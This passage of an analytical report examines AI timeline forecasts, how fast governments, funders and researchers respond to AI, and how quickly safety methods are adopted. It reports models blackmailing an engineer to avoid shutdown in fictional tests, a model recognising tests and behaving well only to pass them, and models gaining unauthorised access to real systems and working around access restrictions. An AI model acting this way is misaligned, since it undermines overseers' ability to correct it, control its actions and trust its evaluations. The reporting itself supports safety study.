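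The November forecast should be treated with some caution. Even the most aggressive version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration from AI by November, and the group couldn't determine what was wrong with the model. It therefore added several simpler extrapolations, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate of the acceleration, the median was February 2027. The methods agree fairly well, but they rely heavily on data from Anthropic, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless someone slowed development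 down.

Some forecasts have also shifted later. During 2025, Lifland moved his median for top-expert-dominating AI from 2031 to 2035, then brought it forward by years the following year. When a well-informed person's estimate changes this much, it would be unwise to treat the latest one as settled.

### Who predicted recent progress best

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The table gives some of his comparisons. FrontierMath consists of difficult mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro consists of programming problems.

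| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
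| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none by now | None |

Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon, and they were only slightly off. Developments they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The *AI 2027* scenario was also among the more accurate forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027.

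Todd attributes his early errors partly to a change in the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024 and the faster rate continued, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one.

This record is a good reason to distrust late dates for automating coding and AI research, because those tasks resemble the tests that forecasters got wrong. It bears less on the panel's median of 2050, because that forecast also depends on cost and on performance in every white-collar occupation. Most forecasters were right that the economy would change little by now. However, the panel answered before the mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Its experts expected a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and one model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. If the institute repeated the survey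 today, the median would probably be earlier.

### The deadline as a probability distribution

A single date doesn't show how uneven the uncertainty is. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 40% of probability between the first two dates covers about two and a half years, while the 40% between the last two covers almost 41. Kokotajlo's median was about two years earlier than Lifland's, but his 90% date, April 2030, was 40 years earlier. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland says he lengthened his forecast to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages. METR's report makes an early date more likely, but it doesn't rule out either problem.

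The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose there is a 50% chance of reaching some milestone before 2028 on that assumption, and a 20% chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent this. The chance of reaching it before 2028 is then 40%.

Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on the milestone. Several well-informed forecasters, using somewhat different methods, expect automated AI research in the late 2020s, so the premise is fairly strong when applied to a fellowship programme that needs ten years to produce researchers. It is more doubtful for AI that outperforms experts in every field. Averaging Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates puts the chance of runaway progress within about three years at a third or a little more. The premise is weakest for visible economic transformation, which many forecasters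 expect to lag well behind what AI can do in a laboratory.

Because the date is so uncertain, Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it either needs more time than 2027 would allow or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

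## How long governments and funders take to act on AI

If AI systems take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, a law that takes five years to pass and apply will be too late, however fast researchers respond to it. The decision lag of recent AI policies, measured from first proposal or signature to a first duty, has ranged from about 90 minutes to more than seven years.

The table shows the main dates. Most of the European ones come from the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and an amendment to it, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A dash means the measure did not go through a legislature, so its total is counted from signature.

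| Measure | First proposal | Signed | Entry into force | First enforceable duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI built into products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, other high-risk AI | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
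| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| EU ban on "nudification" apps | January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 | 10½ months |
| White House accord | — | September 2026 | September 2026 | December 2026 (voluntary) | 3 months |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models | — | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | About 90 minutes |

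### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiations lasted just over three years. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites the Act as an example of rules that take years to make while the technology changes in months.

The duties then took effect in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, applied from February 2025, and duties for companies that make general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The European Commission could enforce the general-purpose model duties only from 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties matter most for advanced AI because they require makers of the most powerful models to address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

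Lawmakers took less than five years over the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for these models, and the issue became urgent only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Enforcement began three years and eight months later.

The duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, have taken longer. They were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. But the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The Digital Omnibus therefore postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12. Once the duties begin, they won't cover a system already on the market unless its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design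 doesn't change, but that is more than nine years after the original proposal. Most systems can therefore take years to meet a duty after it begins, as with a rule that applies only to new power stations.

The EU amended the Act in about eight months, although CFG had expected it to be difficult to amend. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force by late July 2026. Most of its provisions reduce companies' work or give them more time, so it may be a poor guide to how fast the EU could impose new duties on them. Its main new prohibition is on nudification apps.

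### American state laws

California's SB 53 took only a year, or 23 months counting from the introduction of its predecessor, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced that broader bill in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of the largest AI developers. SB 53 dropped the audit requirement and mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

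New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after its introduction. The governor negotiated changes for another six months before signing it, and developers then got a year to prepare. From January 2027 they must report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (November 2026) in *New York RAISE Act*.

Illinois has adopted the audits that California rejected. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) reports that Illinois signed its law in July 2026 and that the audits start in 2028. A bill already included these audits in February 2024, so they will have taken almost four years to become binding on anyone in the United States.

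### A narrow ban on a bill already in progress

On 15 January 2026, 57 members of the European Parliament demanded a ban on AI nudification after people used Grok, the AI model on the social network X, to make sexual images of real people without their consent (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). The Council, which represents national governments, added a ban to the Digital Omnibus on 13 March, according to a briefing by the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the ban took effect on 2 December.

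Lawmakers saved time by using a bill that was already under discussion. They also had a deadline, because the original high-risk duties would have begun on 2 August if the Omnibus had not passed by then. The ban was also narrow, and few politicians were willing to defend the apps. A general duty to make AI safe would be broader and would face more political opposition.

The ten and a half months also exclude the time before the scandal, though nudification apps had existed for years. The AI Act requires the Commission to review its list of banned practices annually, but according to MLex, the Commission missed the first deadline, in August 2025. A decision lag measured from a formal proposal can be short because officials ignored the problem until it caused a scandal.

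### Existing powers and voluntary promises

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

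The Commerce Department could act this fast because it already had a suitable tool. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, it most likely relied on export regulations under a 2018 statute. These let officials send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule usually needs. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Congress had done the slow work of legislating in 2018, so the department could act within days, much as earlier coronavirus research let Moderna design a vaccine within days.

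SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It needed no legal power because the companies agreed to it. It contained four commitments but no dates (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). President Trump named the heads of a task force five days later (Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*), and the task force and the companies set the dates on 3 December.

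By the end of December, each company is supposed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January 2027. The controls are meant partly to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Six companies and a few officials could agree on these steps in a meeting, whereas the EU needed agreement from 27 governments and a parliament.

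### What speed costs

The accord is due to put auditors into AI companies at least a year before the Illinois law does. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, and Stan points out that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also promise only to "aim" for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January. An auditor hired voluntarily may still find serious problems, but the company can limit what the auditor sees or end the arrangement.

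The export controls were binding but didn't last. On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Their legal basis was also uncertain, so a court might have struck them down if they had stayed in place. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, and notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review raises similar doubts.

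Other executive measures on AI have also been short-lived. The Trump administration revoked Biden's 2023 order on safety testing and later rescinded a Biden administration rule that put the weights of advanced models under export control. A new president can cancel an order in a day, while repealing the AI Act would require new EU legislation. Legislation is still only partly secure, since the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties before most of them had applied.

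How long a policy lasts matters less for an emergency stop than for steering research. The June order took two models offline within hours, which was roughly what the government wanted. But a company deciding whether to spend two years developing better safeguards needs some idea of what the rules will be in two years. If AI companies are as slow to trust a change as the inventors in Popp's model of energy patents, controls that last 18 days will have very little effect on their research plans. Chatham House likewise argues that the policy's volatility sends confusing signals to markets.

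Secrecy causes a similar problem. An executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit new models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Finishing it in two months was fast, but a start-up or university group can't design safeguards to meet requirements it hasn't seen.

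Fast decisions also leave less time to check the facts. The government's side described the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards as a way to make a working cyberweapon. Anthropic said the flaw exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set standards and a process for such cases, and Anthropic also wants a statutory process. Creating that process would take longer, but officials could then act quickly and would probably reverse fewer decisions.

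### Whether companies act before a rule binds

The full time a government takes to decide on a rule matters less if companies prepare before the rule takes effect, as drug companies did for Medicare Part D. There is weaker evidence that companies prepare early for AI rules.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a year before the Commission could enforce the underlying duties. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. By August 2026, more than 180 organisations had also signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission, although existing systems had until December to add machine-readable marks. Signing takes little effort, and several of the largest developers already had safety policies that resembled parts of the general-purpose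 code, so it is unclear how much the prospect of enforcement changed what they did.

xAI restricted Grok's ability to produce nude images months before the EU ban, but it was probably responding to the EU's existing powers more than to a ban that nobody had yet drafted. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that the Commission had opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025.

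OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June 2026, reportedly at the government's request. No published rule required this, but a competitor had just lost access to its own two best models. These cases suggest that companies respond within weeks to a threat that officials can carry out immediately, though they may not respond as fast to a requirement that takes effect in two years.

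### How long research money takes

Researchers in the United States can wait up to 20 months for a grant, according to Fist and colleagues, and lead researchers spend almost half their time on grant paperwork. AI safety programmes have generally been faster, as the table shows.

| Programme | Announcement | First awards | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | October 2023 | 8 months |
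| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | July 2025 | February 2026 | 7 months |
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | December 2023 | Decisions promised by mid-March 2024 | 3 months |

These waits start when the funder announces the programme, so they leave out the time spent designing it and finding the money. They also end before the research starts. If a typical Alignment Project grant takes one or two years to produce results, most results from the first round will appear between early 2027 and early 2028, or 19 to 31 months after the announcement. The wait for a grant decision would make up between a fifth and two fifths of that time.

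Funders can decide much faster than this. In April 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen and several colleagues started Fast Grants, a privately funded scheme for Covid-19 research that promised decisions within 48 hours. They used a short application form and a small group of expert reviewers. Such a scheme will probably fund some weak projects that a longer review would have rejected. But funders have less reason than legislators to be slow, because a bad grant wastes only money and the researchers' time, while a bad law burdens everyone who has to obey it.

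Funding programmes that move quickly may not last. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, about two months after the team was due to choose its grantees. A one-off grant can pay for a project a researcher already has in mind, but it gives a student little reason to choose a career in the field.

Public agencies could also use powers they already have. Fist and colleagues recommend Other Transactions Authority, which lets American agencies make awards outside the usual grant rules. Agencies could use it to make fast grants and larger grants to whole institutions. The larger grants can pay for the engineers and computing power that AI research often needs.

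They also suggest making some decisions before the technology is ready. AI may soon be able to rewrite critical infrastructure software to make it more secure, but slow government purchasing would delay its use, so officials should fix the purchasing process now. A government could also agree in advance to stockpile protective equipment if tests of an early AI model showed that it could help make biological weapons. Officials would still have to confirm the test results, but they wouldn't have to negotiate the budget and contracts after the danger had appeared.

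## How quickly AI research responds to a new incentive

Researchers take time to respond after a new grant, rule or price takes effect. Premise 3 of the case against steering holds that AI researchers will take about as long as inventors in other fields. AI's own record is short, but two events in late 2022 help test this premise. In October the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made research on language models more rewarding almost everywhere.

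### Research topics after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Eger, Leiter and colleagues (2023) searched the titles and abstracts of 20,843 papers on machine learning and language processing posted to the preprint server arXiv in the first half of 2023. In January, ChatGPT and large language models were each mentioned in fewer than 2% of papers. The share mentioning ChatGPT reached 6% in late March, and the share mentioning large language models reached almost 12% in the week of 21 May. The May peak is partly an artefact, because final versions of papers for ACL, a leading language-processing conference, were due that week and many authors probably posted theirs to arXiv at the same time.

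Some of the rise may also reflect a change of vocabulary, since "large language model" became the usual name for systems that researchers had called other things. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, reduced this problem by searching for a longer list of terms, including older models such as Google's BERT. By their count, language models were the subject of 29% of language-processing papers from 2018 to 2022 and 55% in the first eight months of 2023. The share grew by a much larger factor in fields that had paid little attention to language models before, such as the study of computers and society, where it rose from 0.8% to 16%.

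Conference papers changed more slowly. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted the papers accepted by five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 a year were about language models, compared with 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences were also growing, so the share rose less steeply, from under 4% to about 8% and then 19%. The research lag is therefore two to six months measured by preprints and one to three years measured by conference papers.

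Khanbayov and Kurban don't claim that ChatGPT caused the shift. In their data, papers on diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise from a random pattern, also rose, from about 128 in 2022 to 757 in 2023 and 2,101 in 2025. That growth followed a technical advance published in 2020. AI topics can evidently take off without a product like ChatGPT, so research on language models might have done so too, perhaps a little later.

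The people who responded came from a wider range of fields than the energy inventors Dugoua and Gerarden followed. Movva and colleagues found that half of first authors on language-model papers in 2023 had never co-written a paper on language processing, up from 41% in 2022. Of these 2,746 newcomers, 57% had published in another field, often computer vision or machine learning. The difference is probably because someone who trains neural networks to recognise images already has most of the skills needed to train them on text, whereas an engine designer knows little about solar cells.

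However, many newcomers applied language models to problems in their own fields. Authors with experience in language processing wrote more of the papers on how the models work and reason, which are closer to what safety research needs. But newcomers wrote more about security.

Besides being an incentive, ChatGPT gave researchers a powerful system they could study without training one themselves, and many early papers just measured how well it did some task. These papers resemble the first solar patents of the 1970s, which used ideas inventors already had. A safety grant provides money but no comparable new system to study, so two to six months is probably close to the fastest response any incentive could produce.

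The extra attention did not go mainly to safety either. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, finds that the topics changed in the second quarter of 2023, as the number of papers rose sharply. Bias and fairness then made up a smaller share of this research, and security remained a small part of it. Making a field more attractive brings in more researchers quickly, but a funder who wants them to work on a particular problem has to pay for work on that problem.

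Publication data also leave out a growing part of AI research. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta together produced 19.3% of language-model papers before 2023 but 13.0% in 2023. Movva and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more secretive or given basic research a lower priority. If secrecy is the reason, research inside the companies may have changed direction faster than the papers show.

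### Chip controls and DeepSeek

On 7 October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections between chips, including the H800, a restricted form of its H100. A second set of rules, issued on 17 October 2023, covered these versions too. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, used H800s to train its V3 model, which it released in December 2024. On 20 January 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks.

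*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the training of DeepSeek's V3 with that of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or worse. V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, while Llama took 30.84 million on better chips. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's training cost about $5.6 million. The widely quoted figure of under $6 million comes from this calculation and leaves out staff and earlier experiments. Some people doubt that DeepSeek reported its chip-hours accurately.

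*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the controls forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. It also credits this pressure for the low operating costs of Chinese models, which the think tank RAND puts at a sixth to a tenth of the costs of comparable American models. On this account, DeepSeek is a case of induced innovation in Hicks's sense, and the lag would be short. DeepSeek published its first paper on a more efficient model design in January 2024, 15 months after the first controls, and released V3 about 27 months after them.

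The best evidence for this account is that DeepSeek did work that only a company with restricted chips would need to do. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek changed how its chips divided the training work to compensate for the H800's slow connections between chips. A company with unrestricted H100s would have gained less from this change. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that money had never been the company's problem and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips".

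This work explains little of the difference between V3 and Llama, though. V3 uses a "mixture of experts", a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the model. It has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but uses about 37 billion of them at a time. Llama uses all 405 billion. The two models learned from similar amounts of text, so one would expect Llama to need about

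405 ÷ 37 ≈ 11 times

as much computation, and it took 11 times as many chip hours. Other differences, such as V3's use of less precise arithmetic and its slower chip connections, seem to have roughly cancelled out.

Google researchers had described a modern form of the mixture of experts in 2017, five years before the controls. The French company Mistral, which faced no shortage caused by American rules, released a model of this kind in December 2023. DeepSeek improved the design, but the basic idea was available to everyone. The chip shortage may still have influenced DeepSeek's decision to use it, since Meta, which had plenty of chips, chose a simpler design that needed more of them. If so, the controls mainly induced DeepSeek to adopt an existing invention.

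There are other reasons to think much of the gain would have come anyway. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that large Chinese companies were still obtaining controlled chips, which would have weakened their incentive to economise. It also treats their success with weaker chips as part of a general improvement in machine-learning software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend, in which the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year. Amodei runs a competitor and supports export controls, but the trend doesn't depend on his opinion of DeepSeek. DeepSeek didn't exist before the controls, so nobody can compare its research before and after them.

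*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. This is some evidence of an induced response, but it comes from chip making, and AI developers can change their software much more easily than chip companies can change their products.

Part of the gain may also come from copying through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI suggested on 29 January 2025 that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models, a claim that was unconfirmed at the time. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six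 Chinese AI firms...*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A chip shortage gives a company more reason to distil, so distillation could also be a response to the controls, but the delay before it would be a lag for imitation rather than invention.

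The controls probably caused DeepSeek's work on chip connections and may have led it to adopt efficient designs sooner. Without them, most of the efficiency gains would probably still have come within a year or two. The case is better evidence of how fast a capable developer can respond to a constraint with a product than of how much the constraint contributed.

### From a safety paper to a released model

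Most safety research has little effect until a developer uses it, so the adoption lag matters as much as the research lag. One method with a clear history is training on written principles. In *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of principles, then trained it on the revised answers. An AI system then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and those judgements guided further training. Anthropic released its first Claude model, trained with this method, in March 2023, three months after the paper.

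| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | Anthropic publishes *Constitutional AI* |
| March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases the Claude 4 models, which sometimes resort to blackmail in fictional tests |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on similar dilemmas, almost never does so in the same tests |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 behaves better in unfamiliar situations too |
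| January 2026 | Anthropic publishes a new constitution |
| May 2026 | Anthropic publishes the research behind the later training |

The new constitution relies more on judgement, whereas the earlier one focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that supported this approach. The Claude 4 models had misbehaved in tests that used fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the cause was the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and gave the models little guidance for situations in which they could act on their own.

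The first attempted fix was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues then tried conversations in which Claude advised a user who faced the dilemma. These conversations differed much more from the test, but they worked as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times larger. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

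Anthropic therefore had a model with a narrow fix about four months after the problem was published, and one with a broader fix after about six. It published the broader method only after using it, so measuring adoption from the paper's date would give a negative lag.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, took longer to become useful. In August 2023, Turner and colleagues showed how to change a language model's behaviour with a "steering vector", which is the difference between the model's internal activity in two kinds of situation. Researchers can add or subtract this vector while the model runs. Anthropic used one in its safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in September 2025, about 25 months after the paper.

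Anthropic used a later method to audit a model before describing the method publicly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of its internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the snapshot from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it doesn't directly ensure that a description is true. But in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model had recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic released the model in February 2026, and the paper appeared in May.

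These lags are probably shorter than typical ones because they come from methods that worked, each used by a company that had invented it or already employed experts in it. A developer that has to learn a method from a competitor's paper may take longer, or may decide it isn't worth adopting.

### Why quick adoption has not solved the problem

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that a fix can seem more successful than it is. The model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted the steering vector for recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 also misbehaved much more often than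 Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They warn that training on examples similar to a test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

The broader training has not prevented all misbehaviour either. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for testing, and an outside company's error had left the models connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic announced changes to its practices on 31 August, a month after its first report.

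In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further, less serious cases. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effects, but safety training should prevent this kind of behaviour.

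Some of the people closest to this work don't consider alignment solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger thought that most current models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He was describing efforts to shape Claude's character that often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

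An incentive can therefore produce a fix for a known fault within months, but a method that works reliably in new situations may take much longer. The wartime attempt to synthesise penicillin failed for a similar reason. Counting the safety methods companies have adopted would overstate progress.

### Researchers, theory and chips

Some inputs to safety research, such as new researchers, take years to produce. American doctorates in computer science typically take about six years from the start of graduate school, judging by the National Science Foundation's annual survey of new doctorates. The first students who could have chosen a doctorate because of ChatGPT started in autumn 2023, so most will finish around 2029. Many will publish useful work before then, so the lag is distributed, meaning that the effect on research is spread over several years.

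People who already have technical skills can move faster. MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, has typically lasted about three months, with an optional extension of six months or more. Three to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of how long an experienced programmer or scientist needs before contributing. The newcomers in Movva and colleagues' study show that many people can make such a move, but the "pivot penalty" that Hill and colleagues found probably applies to these newcomers too.

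Theory is slower and harder to predict. In May 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed "debate" as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person judges which made the better case. In December 2020 researchers described a serious weakness: a dishonest debater can make an argument so complicated that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't find the error. In June 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published a form of debate that avoids this weakness under certain assumptions. It took seven years to get from the proposal to this partial theoretical answer, which still needs much more work to become a tested product. Only a few people worked on the problem, so more money might have shortened the wait. AI's new ability to prove theorems might have shortened it too.

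Governments have a growing reason to want security features built into chips, which depend on manufacturing as well as research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls assume someone can check who is using a chip after its sale, and whether a middleman has sent it to another country. The controls provide no way to check either.

Chipmakers can quickly remove a capability from an existing chip. Reuters reported in November 2022, about a month after the export controls, that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections. The government had warned the company in August. Adding a security feature takes longer. Nvidia announced in March 2022 that its H100 would support "confidential computing", which protects data during processing and lets a chip prove what software it is running. Customers got general access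 to it in April 2024, 25 months later, and the design work had begun before the announcement.

A feature that isn't yet in any design would also have to wait for a new generation of chips, which Nvidia introduced about every two years until 2024. The feature would then take about another year to reach half of all chips in use, if the world's stock doubles annually. The whole process would plausibly take three to five years, or less if a software update can use hardware already on the chip. China's response to the controls suggests a similar pace for hardware. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* notes that Chinese producers planned to ship HBM3, a type of fast memory used in AI chips, by 2026, more than three years after the first controls.

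### Choosing measures that will be ready in time

Google DeepMind has built these differences into its plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues were highly uncertain when powerful AI would arrive but found it plausible by 2030. They therefore wanted an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put into effect quickly if necessary. They concentrated on measures that fit easily into the way developers already train models, such as better human oversight during training, monitoring a model's actions and limiting what it can access.

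Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether those would be ready in time. The quicker methods are more improvised and have "rough edges". Their approach also assumes that AI capabilities won't jump very far all at once, so researchers can test each safeguard on one generation of models and correct it before the next. Progress could be fast without violating this assumption, but if it were fast enough, researchers would have little calendar time to make corrections.

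The company's interpretability team made a similar choice. Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the previous year the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems it could help solve directly. Anthropic's team moved in the same direction during the following year. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, citing recent misbehaviour by models and the growing difficulty of monitoring them through their written reasoning. These teams could redirect their existing staff within about a year, far less time than it takes to train new researchers.

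Favouring quick research makes sense for a company that may have only a few years before transformative AI arrives, but it could leave slower work neglected. Budish and colleagues found that drug companies favour cancer treatments with short trials for a similar reason. A public funder could pay for theory that companies have dropped, although this work will help only if transformative AI takes longer to arrive than the companies fear.

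The table below leaves out the time governments and funders take to decide. "Measured" means the lag comes from recorded dates, often in a single case.

| Intervention | Start and end of the lag | Typical lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a company's security practices | Incident report to announced changes | 1 month | Measured, one case |
| Removing a capability from an existing chip | Export rule to replacement chip | 1 to 3 months | Measured, one case |
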